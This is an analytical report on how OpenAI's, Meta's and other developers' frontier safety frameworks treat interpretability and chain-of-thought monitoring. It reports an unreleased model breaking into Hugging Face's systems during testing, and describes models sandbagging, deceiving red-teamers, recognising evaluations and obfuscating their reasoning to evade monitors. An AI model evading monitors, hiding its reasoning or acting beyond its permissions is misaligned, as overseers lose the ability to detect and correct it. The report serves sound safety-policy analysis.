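# Interpretability in the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Meta, xAI and other AI developers

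## What safety frameworks are and what interpretability could do in them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later.

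By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Going by METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the eight remaining signatories had published nothing. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI are probably the best known of the six. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices.

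Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A developer could use it to argue that a model is not misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue harmful aims of its own. How much weight that argument carries depends on its role in the developer's safety framework.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because its parts are easy to separate. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One area it tracks is biology and chemistry, where the threat is that terrorists without state backing carry out more attacks with known biological or chemical agents.

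OpenAI then turns the threat into a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it requires more safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests for this with capability evaluations during development and before release. It tries to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

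If the model crosses the threshold, OpenAI requires security controls, and it requires safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter, a monitor or training that teaches a model to refuse. Each safeguard needs its own test, called an efficacy assessment. To test a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, testers might spend weeks disguising such questions and count how many get through. An appendix to OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards and efficacy assessments, with one part for malicious users and another for a misaligned model.

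An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model reaches a higher threshold, "Critical", if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level and says it would halt further development until it had.

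A developer who follows this scheme can defend a release by showing either that the model falls short of the threshold, in which case the developer doesn't need to provide evidence about safeguards, or that the safeguards work. Not every framework has all the parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in seven.

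### Why misalignment is harder to test for than misuse

In the biological example, the adversary is a person, and a tester can play that role because they know roughly what a terrorist would ask. If a model were misaligned, the adversary would be the model being tested, so its good behaviour in a test would be much weaker evidence of safety.

One reason is that catastrophic behaviour may be rare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that behavioural red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) cannot give strong evidence that a model is not scheming, because the model could take catastrophic actions too rarely for any to occur during testing. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong ((1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). After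 release, the same model would act catastrophically about ten times in its first million tasks. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the developer would need around 300,000 clean runs, each realistic enough to give the model an opportunity to misbehave.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, could pass every test and still fail in use, however many tests are run. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, includes this case in its definition of deception, which covers a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". OpenAI calls the same problem "sandbagging" and lists it among its research categories, areas that do not yet meet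 its criteria for full tracking. It proposes finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. An upper bound makes sense for ability but is much less useful for propensity, what a model tends to do, because the cautious assumption would simply be that the model is willing to deceive.

Perhaps for this reason, the frameworks treat misalignment unevenly. METR's table of the threats covered by each of the twelve frameworks lists misalignment by name only for Google DeepMind. For Naver and xAI, it lists loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. OpenAI's framework includes misalignment indirectly, as something that calls for safeguards once a model is dangerous for other reasons, such as skill at cyberattacks.

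Interpretability is attractive because it could provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's behavior. If an intention to deceive leaves some trace in what a model computes, researchers could look for that trace during ordinary, harmless tasks, without waiting for the model to act on the intention. This might work even on a model that hides its aims by behaving well, since researchers could still examine its computations.

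### Interpretability and legible reasoning

Interpretability, in the strict sense, means explaining or changing a model's behaviour by examining its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

One simple way to study a model's activations is to record them on two sets of texts, such as true and false statements, and train a small classifier (a "probe") to tell the sets apart from the activations alone. Researchers then run the probe during the model's normal use and look for moments when the model asserts something as true but its activations resemble those for false statements. Other techniques alter the activations or the weights to test whether the model's behaviour changes as the researchers' explanation predicts.

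The promise of evidence independent of behaviour is somewhat overstated, though, because a probe learns from texts that somebody has labelled. Labelling texts as true or false is easy, but nobody has a set of confirmed examples of a model planning to act against its developer. A researcher can make some by training a model to misbehave, but has to hope that a naturally misaligned model would look the same inside. Probes also give only a partial view of the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper about reading models' reasoning, cautions that activations at one layer do not represent the whole process behind a model's prediction.

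Legible reasoning is different from interpretability. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is legible when a person or another model can read it and it reflects what the model does. Failures of the second condition are harder to notice. The paper *Chain of thought is not explainability* draws on earlier studies to argue that written reasoning frequently diverges from the computation that drives the answer. It concludes that such reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability".

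Developers can still make good use of a model's written reasoning, chiefly by having an automated monitor check it for signs of harmful intent. But the model produces this chain of thought just as it produces its answers, and training can shape both, so reading it is closer to observing the model's behaviour than to examining its internal workings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions, and recommends this kind of monitoring as one safeguard among several.

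In their safety frameworks, developers use "interpretability" and "interpretably" both for the study of a model's internals and for legible reasoning. A commitment that a model will reason interpretably may mean only that it will reason in English sentences that a person can follow. If the developer would examine text that the model wrote, the passage concerns legible reasoning, whatever word it uses.

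### Five jobs for interpretability

A framework can do anything from giving interpretability no role to letting it block a release. The table lists five roles from weakest to strongest. A crude test for each is what the framework would require the developer to do differently if the developer stopped all its interpretability work.

| Job | What the framework contains | If the work stopped |
|---|---|---|
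| Not mentioned | No reference to examining activations or weights | Nothing changes |
| Research aim | A statement that the developer studies interpretability or hopes to use it | The developer misses an aspiration; no release depends on it |
| Matter for disclosure | A duty to report certain facts, for example that a training method made a model harder to interpret | The developer may have something to report, and can still release |
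| Optional safeguard | An entry in a list of measures or tests from which the developer may choose | The developer chooses a different entry |
| Required evidence | A rule that a model above some threshold cannot go ahead without an interpretability result | The model does not go ahead |

The order reflects how much weight interpretability could have in a decision about safety, not how binding the wording is. Optional safeguards therefore rank above duties to disclose, even though a duty to disclose can be quite strict. A developer that uses an optional safeguard can offer the result as a reason to believe a model is safe, whereas outsiders learn from a disclosure only that one possible source of reassurance has weakened.

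Optional safeguards still deserve suspicion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the strongest form of this criticism in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The LessWrong post makes the narrower complaint that OpenAI has to pass only an unspecified subset of the efficacy assessments for misalignment. On either reading, the step from an optional safeguard to required evidence is the largest on the scale.

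Legible reasoning needs a separate rating on the same scale, because a framework could easily make chain-of-thought monitoring an optional safeguard and leave out interpretability.

### What the Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the EU Code require

Three texts set out what developers' safety frameworks should contain. If any of them required interpretability, including it in a framework would be weak evidence of a developer's own confidence in it.

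The oldest is the set of voluntary commitments from Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories agree to assess risks across a model's life, taking into account how well their safeguards work. They also agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they will do if they cannot. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining paragraphs cover internal accountability, public transparency, the role of outsiders and investment in better risk assessment.

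The commitments prescribe little about method. A signatory may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The commitments mention red-teaming but not interpretability, although the paragraph on investing in better risk assessment could naturally have included it as a research aim.

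California's Senate Bill 53 is a binding law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a published framework must address. Most are familiar from the Seoul commitments, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors, the security of model weights and governance. The tenth requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a misalignment problem that can arise before release. The statute lets developers choose what evidence to use.

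SB 53 may affect the wording of safety frameworks more than their substance. It requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A company that wrote "we will verify alignment with interpretability tools" would be legally required to do so, so its lawyers would probably prefer "may" rather than "will".

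The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code is the most detailed of the three, and it too is voluntary. Providers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains; the Commission's power to demand information or order recalls dates from 2 August 2026. A provider that signs the Code must write a framework containing:

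- the points in a model's life that trigger extra evaluations;
- the criteria, including "systemic risk tiers", by which the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, with the mitigations that each tier calls for;
- estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far;
- an account of how outside parties, governments among them, influence decisions to proceed;
- the allocation of responsibility and the process for updates.

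The provider may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for the chance that someone circumvents or subverts the mitigations. Loss of control is one of four risks that every provider must assess. Its tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may also take propensities into account. So a provider could meet this part of the Code by demonstrating that its model is too weak to escape control, without showing whether it would try.

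The chapter does not use the word "interpretability". Its closest provision requires providers to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, which may, where appropriate, include its "activations, gradients, logits" and its chains of thought. Interpretability methods analyze activations and gradients (measures of how the output would change if the model's numbers changed), but the provision leaves open whether anyone uses them to look for misalignment. The chapter also includes a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" in a long list of possible sources of risk.

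The Code gives chain of thought more attention. Under the Code, outside evaluators who study a model after its release should have access to its chains of thought where these exist. The examples of mitigations include filtering out training data that might cause "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" and emerging techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning". One example of a change to report to the EU's AI Office is that "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". The glossary's advice on making evaluations valid includes reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings' and legible by evaluators". This comes close to assuming that the written text shows what happens inside the model, which *Chain of thought is not explainability* disputes. On the five-job scale, the Code makes legible reasoning both something to disclose and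 an optional safeguard, and its one concrete provision for interpretability is access to the data.

The Code could demand more through one requirement. Providers must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. The examples that follow are ordinary: more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and careful prompts. But if interpretability became the best available way of catching a model that deceives its testers, a provider would have trouble justifying not using it.

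## OpenAI: interpretability as an optional safeguard

The Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the EU Code all allow developers to ignore interpretability. OpenAI included it in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, but only in the appendix of example safeguards. It appears there in one entry about malicious users and another about a misaligned model. A further entry contains the word "interpretably", but it is about written reasoning that people can read. The body of the framework, where OpenAI sets its thresholds and explains who makes decisions, does not mention interpretability.

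### Steering a model away from misuse

OpenAI built the appendix around claims it might make to argue that a model is safe. It could claim, for example, that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each claim, OpenAI lists safeguards that could support it and ways to test whether those safeguards work.

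OpenAI lists interpretability under the claim that users cannot get dangerous help from the model. The entry reads "Interpretability-based approaches, like activation steering, that directly edit models' thinking at inference time", where inference means running a model after training. The more familiar alternatives are training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from the model or its training data, and hardening it against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around refusals.

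In the simplest form of activation steering, researchers give a model two sets of prompts, such as requests that it refuses and requests that it answers. They record the activations at one layer and subtract the average for the answered requests from the average for the refused ones. The result is a vector, v, that points roughly from answering towards refusing. When a user sends a new request, the developer's software adds αv to the activations at that layer, where α sets the strength of the steering. If α is about right, the model refuses requests that it would otherwise have answered. If α is too large, the model may also refuse harmless requests or produce nonsense.

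This could help against a user who disguises a question about a pathogen, because the push doesn't depend on the model recognising the question from its wording. But it provides no evidence about the model's aims, since this half of the appendix deals with human adversaries. OpenAI does add that such safeguards can complement its case against misalignment, because they also limit what a misaligned model can do with its abilities.

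### Steering a model away from deception

For a misaligned model OpenAI offers five possible claims:

- the model is not capable of acting autonomously;
- it applies human values consistently, even in new settings (Value Alignment);
- it follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm (Instruction Alignment);
- people and AI monitors would detect and stop harmful actions;
- the system around the model gives it no means of causing the harm.

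OpenAI has to address every plausible known route to severe harm, but one claim can be enough for each route.

The second mention of interpretability is under Value Alignment, which lists only two safeguards. One is "generalization from specified or trained values", which relies on training having worked well enough to carry over to new situations. The other is "Steering or interpretability to control misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". Although interpretability is optional in the framework as a whole, this entry is the only one under Value Alignment that goes beyond training.

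The wording leaves OpenAI a lot of room, though. Because of the "or", steering alone would be enough, and a developer can steer a model without understanding much about it. For example, researchers could collect activations from cases where a model lies and cases where it tells the truth, find a unit vector u that separates them, and remove the component along u by replacing each activation h with h − (h·u)u. The model may lie less afterwards, even if nobody has investigated whether it was inclined to deceive its developer. The word "control" also suggests that OpenAI is proposing to suppress deception here, rather than to show that a model has no tendency to deceive.

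Steering also inherits the problem with probes: lies that researchers prompted might not resemble the deception of a model that wants to avoid discovery.

OpenAI's other route to Value Alignment, training, is unfinished. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, partly to help them apply human values in unfamiliar situations. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, OpenAI acknowledges that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

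### Why the tests matter more than the safeguards

To rely on Value Alignment, OpenAI would need evidence that the safeguards had worked. The tests it suggests are almost entirely behavioural. Red-teamers would build environments and write adversarial requests to find the limits of the model's values, and any harmful action, including deception, would count as evidence of misalignment. OpenAI would also look for unexpected failures in past deployments through user reports, monitoring and manual inspection. For Instruction Alignment, it suggests large-scale use or testing in realistic settings. For misuse, it suggests red-teaming, counts of known jailbreaks, bounties and benchmarks.

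OpenAI does not propose in these columns to examine activations or weights to find out whether a safeguard has worked. "Monitoring" could include this, since a monitor can read activations as well as text, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Interpretability is therefore a possible safeguard against misalignment, but OpenAI would check whether it worked by looking at the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model deceives red-teamers in 40 of 1,000 trials before steering and in none of 1,000 afterwards. The steering may have removed the tendency to deceive, or it may only have made deception rarer, since a model that deceives in 0.3% of trials still has about a 5% chance of showing no deception in 1,000. The model may also have recognised the trials as tests. More behavioural tests would help detect rarer deception but would do little to rule out that the model recognised the tests.

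Researchers could train a new probe on examples of deception that they had not used for steering, and check whether the steered model's activations still resembled those for deception. A positive result would suggest that the steering had hidden the problem. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the probe could have missed it.

OpenAI could run such a test under the existing framework. Its procedure is to identify methods of measuring each safeguard's efficacy and a threshold the safeguard must reach, with no limit on the methods. OpenAI also describes the appendix as illustrative, warns that "many of the techniques require further research", and says the lists should not be treated as complete. The gap in the tests column is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do for a particular model, but better evidence of what it thought it could reasonably offer as proof in April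 2025. Behavioural tests are the obvious choice against human misuse, because a tester can play the adversary. OpenAI may have used them for misalignment out of habit, though they are much less convincing there.

### Reasoning that people can review

The word "interpretably" appears in an entry under the claim about oversight: "Model's reasoning is provided faithfully and interpretably to humans to review". The entries around it are an AI monitor that supervises the model's actions, human approval of those actions, and a log that nobody can edit. Reviewers would read the model's chain of thought, so the entry is about legible reasoning.

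"Faithfully" is the more demanding of the two adverbs, but none of the tests listed beside the claim directly measures faithfulness. Monitors that looked only at the model's actions could pass all of them.

Even so, the tests for oversight are stronger than those for Value Alignment. OpenAI suggests that red-teamers train an "arbitrarily adversarial agent", or pretend to be one, and measure how often the monitors catch harmful behaviour. Because this test assumes that the model is hostile, the result doesn't depend on the real model revealing its intentions. The test is less reliable if the red-teamers' agent is worse at hiding than a real misaligned model would be. On the scale of five jobs, legible reasoning and interpretability are both optional safeguards in this framework, but the framework offers a more credible way to test whether legible reasoning works.

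### When OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards

All of this matters only if a model triggers the requirement for misalignment safeguards, and most dangerous abilities don't. At the High threshold OpenAI requires security controls in all three areas that it tracks. The other requirements differ:

| Area | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Before release outside OpenAI | None |
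| Cybersecurity | For release outside OpenAI | For large-scale deployment inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | None | None |

OpenAI singles out cybersecurity because a model that could bypass sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. OpenAI does not define "large-scale".

The row for self-improvement is harder to defend. A model reaches High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Such a model might write much of the code for its successors, which would give it an unusually good opportunity for sabotage if it were misaligned.

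A misalignment requirement could also come from Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, which OpenAI lists as a research category. If a model has this ability and also has High or Critical ability in any tracked area, the listed response is to require a safeguards report on misalignment, covering how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. This would include a biologically dangerous model that could act on its own. But OpenAI puts these responses under the heading "Potential response" and says it will decide on milestones for deployment as the category matures.

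In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the two passages hard to reconcile and was unsure whether a model with High cyber capability always needs misalignment safeguards or only if it also has Long-range Autonomy. OpenAI's cybersecurity requirement doesn't include that condition, but its description of the risk does, so both readings are reasonable. The answer matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has assessed as High in cybersecurity.

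For a model at High, OpenAI also requires security controls during development but misalignment safeguards only for deployment. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed the company's underestimate of what the model could do. A rule that applies to large-scale internal deployment would not clearly have covered that model, however dangerous it was.

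### The 2023 beta and the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI released the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. According to Stein-Perlman, it contained a single sentence on misalignment. For models at the "critical" level of risk before safeguards, OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to begin tasks of critical risk unless explicitly told to. He found the sentence frustrating because OpenAI didn't explain how it would obtain such evidence or how much would be enough.

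In version 2 OpenAI lists methods but no longer asks for dependable evidence of alignment. It can instead argue that monitors would catch a misaligned model or that the model lacks the permissions it would need to do harm. This isn't obviously a weaker standard, since a convincing demonstration that a model could do no harm even if it tried might be more valuable than a doubtful one that it wouldn't try. But it does make interpretability less necessary, because OpenAI no longer has to show anything about the model's dispositions, as the beta's sentence would have required and where behavioural evidence is weakest.

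Version 2 also split up the earlier Model Autonomy category. Self-improvement became its own tracked category, while Long-range Autonomy and the ability to replicate and resist shutdown became research categories. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough for full tracking. As a result, the abilities most closely connected with a model acting against its developer have no thresholds of their own.

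In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In this document OpenAI defines a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. The document does not mention interpretability.

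It does cover loss of control, which OpenAI divides into three tiers:

- At Tier 1 a model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
- At Tier 2 its work is broadly equivalent to an expert's, and it can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring.
- At Tier 3 it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring the model and its chain of thought "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that it is escaping human control.

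OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It defines the upper two partly by the failure of chain-of-thought monitoring, which is a sensible warning sign but leaves open what OpenAI would use instead. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, since a model's activations may be revealing even when its written reasoning is misleading. OpenAI promises appropriate mitigations but doesn't attach particular safeguards to any tier. Its ways of finding out whether it needs more mitigations include threat intelligence, classifiers, automated detection, human review, investigations and consultation with experts. If the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model.

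OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement of the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. However, OpenAI has designated the new document as its framework under SB 53, so the legal duty to comply applies most clearly to that document, which does not include interpretability. The entries on steering are in the Preparedness Framework, which the company treats as its own policy. Since those entries are optional, moving them into the new document might not have added much of an obligation.

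### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Stein-Perlman calls version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks" in the subtitle of the newsletter version of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He considers it better because OpenAI now takes account of misalignment in models it uses internally.

His main complaint is that OpenAI's requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk doesn't set a level of assurance. He argues that this standard would be right for any dangerous capability, so it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. One developer might spend a week on red-teaming and another might commission a year of outside testing, and both could report that they had sufficiently minimised the risk.

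He also rates the five claims separately. He accepts the argument that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously, with some reservations about which abilities OpenAI would measure. He is very concerned about Value Alignment and Instruction Alignment, because OpenAI seems to think that behavioural tests, or even the record of earlier models, could establish them. He thinks oversight and restricted permissions could be good arguments, but he expects OpenAI's assessments of them to have deep methodological flaws.

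The reliance on earlier models deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A model's good record is reasonable evidence about a slightly improved successor, but poor evidence about one that is newly able to recognise tests or evade monitors, which is the kind of model misalignment safeguards are for.

One of his objections goes too far. He writes that OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards, which includes deception and collusion with monitors, doesn't seem to interact with the misalignment section. OpenAI does connect the two, because it requires its safeguards to be robust to any such ability or tendency it discovers in a model with High or Critical capability. But a model that deceives its testers well enough won't trigger this requirement, so his broader worry still stands.

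He doesn't trust the process to make up for vague standards, either. He advises readers to assume OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. The framework gives this view some support, since OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, make the final decisions and can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision, but he doubts it would object successfully.

He does not mention interpretability in the post. This fits his argument, because adding another entry to a list of optional safeguards would leave the level of assurance just as vague. A threshold for an interpretability result might address his concern, but so might a demanding threshold for something else.

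OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Its best defence is probably that the appendix was never meant as a standard, and that the company sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard when it assesses a particular model. That would answer the charge that no standard exists, but outsiders still couldn't see the standard in advance. On alignment, the company has since moved closer to his position. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it concedes that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and says that it therefore relies heavily on security and sandboxing.

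### Astra and the missing third version

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also said it would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards, which would have to protect against both misalignment and malicious people.

That situation arose in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also monitored every application in which Astra acted as an agent,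 including during training and evaluation. OpenAI said the monitors read the model's chain of thought, and it mentioned this use of legible reasoning before its other responses to misalignment.

On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold. The document's link to the Preparedness Framework still led to the announcement of the April 2025 version, so the update that OpenAI had expected to make beforehand had not appeared.

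It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its rule on halting development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a partial halt. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, but some training and evaluation of Astra met the new standards. OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards in its posts, since the rule doesn't say where it must specify them and the September post has a section on what Critical capability requires. But a post doesn't have to go through the Safety Advisory Group's review of changes to the framework, and the framework itself had no standard that month for the level Astra had reached.

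OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a third version by the start of December. It has turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

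OpenAI's practice already goes beyond the April 2025 text in one respect. Since August the company has required activation classifiers, detectors that read a model's internal activity, as the first stage of monitoring for its most capable training runs. In November it also agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyse its models during training, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for their findings is OpenAI's own researchers. The classifiers give interpretability a firmer place than any entry in the framework does, but they are meant to catch bad behaviour as it happens, and a run can go ahead without an interpretability result showing that the model is aligned.

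The clearest hint about future thresholds is a December proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, that AI developers agree on successive capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold should prioritise monitorability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In its November post, OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's "reasoning and actions", giving the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat. If the new framework adopts that definition, OpenAI could hold back a model because its written reasoning had become uninformative, while interpretability remained one of the tools for monitoring it.

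## Meta: a duty to disclose training that reduces interpretability

Meta has promised that if a change in training makes a model less interpretable, it will disclose that in the report it publishes about the model. Meta mentions interpretability only as something a model could lose, whereas OpenAI lists it as a safeguard it could use.

### From misuse to loss of control

Meta's first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), contained no promise to disclose training that reduces interpretability. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It described catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could produce them, then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" anyone to carry out a scenario. In all of these scenarios, the danger came from people. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, complained that Meta had considered only misuse,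 and found it strange that the company had ignored AI agents when experts expected them to be a major trend that year.

The policy is about misuse, and the body of the document does not mention interpretability. Meta came closest to addressing misalignment when it said that its tests should account for abilities, such as deception, that could make the results unreliable. It didn't set a threshold for deception or name a way to detect it.

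Meta published version 2 on 7 April 2026 under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It added loss of control as a third area of risk and made its thresholds easier to reach, because a model now has to "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario rather than uniquely enable it. But Meta also softened the measures that apply once a model reaches a threshold, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for a High model and from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for a Critical one.

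The change at Critical is smaller than it looks from the labels. Under the 2025 rule Meta would have paused development, looked for mitigations and resumed once it had adequate ones. Under the new rule it may continue only if it has finished its risk assessments and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". However, a company under commercial pressure would probably prefer the looser wording in Meta's table of thresholds, which allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

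What counts as validating a safeguard matters a lot for loss of control. Meta can attack a filter for biological questions and count the refusals, and it gives example figures for how many refusals would be enough. For loss of control, its example figures are scores on behavioural benchmarks for honesty and agentic misalignment. A model could pass these benchmarks by recognising that it is being tested.

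### What Meta has promised to disclose

Meta publishes a "preparedness report" for each frontier model it releases. Among other things, the report must disclose known issues that could prevent safety test results from carrying over to the real world. Meta's first example of such an issue is "changes to the training process that reduce interpretability", which it illustrates with "evidence that the training process may cause obfuscation of a model's reasoning".

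"Interpretability" could have its strict sense here, or it could mean legible reasoning, in which case the promise covers training that makes the chain of thought less readable or less honest. The example supports the second reading, and so does Meta's later usage. In its first preparedness report, Meta calls the chain of thought the model's "internal reasoning" and mentions "obfuscating chain-of-thought" as one way a model could undermine a monitor. The strict reading remains possible, since the example doesn't define the term.

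The two readings come apart in a simple case. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a detector finds signs of deception. The model is then trained to minimise

L = L_task + λs,

where L_task measures how badly it does its ordinary work, s is the detector's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower s by deceiving less, or by deceiving in a way that the detector misses. If the detector reads the chain of thought, the result may be innocent-looking reasoning that no longer reflects what the model is doing. Meta would clearly have to disclose evidence of that. If the detector is a probe, the deception may instead survive in activations that the probe can't recognise, while the written reasoning stays as it was. Meta would have to disclose this only on the strict reading.

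On either reading, Meta doesn't have to do any interpretability work. It has to disclose only *known* issues, and it can know that a model's activations have become harder to interpret only if somebody tried to interpret them before and after the change. A developer without interpretability researchers would have nothing to report, and would have more to report if it looked harder. This matters less for legible reasoning, because people who read transcripts for other purposes might notice that the reasoning has become strange.

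Meta may also redact information to protect trade secrets, and this could easily include the details of a new training method. It promises to explain its redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk, so readers might at least learn that something was withheld.

A more serious gap concerns models that Meta uses only internally. Meta promises regular assessments of their catastrophic risk and, "as appropriate", a summary for the authorities, but it does not repeat its promise to disclose training that reduces interpretability. Yet it expects loss of control to be about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind. Meta could spend months using a model that had lost its legible reasoning before the public learned of it, and the public might never learn of it if Meta did not release the model.

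One strength of the promise is that it applies to every frontier model Meta releases, however weak. A model that falls short of Meta's first capability checks for loss of control needs no specific mitigations, but Meta must still disclose what it knows about the model's training. SB 53 probably also gives the promise some legal force.

### The two abilities Meta wants to keep

Meta counts a failure as loss of control only if people have no feasible way of regaining control over AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow, many of which it considers impossible to foresee. Its threat modelling suggested that many of the ways a catastrophe could happen involve the same few controls failing, so Meta defined its catastrophic outcomes as the failure of two of those controls.

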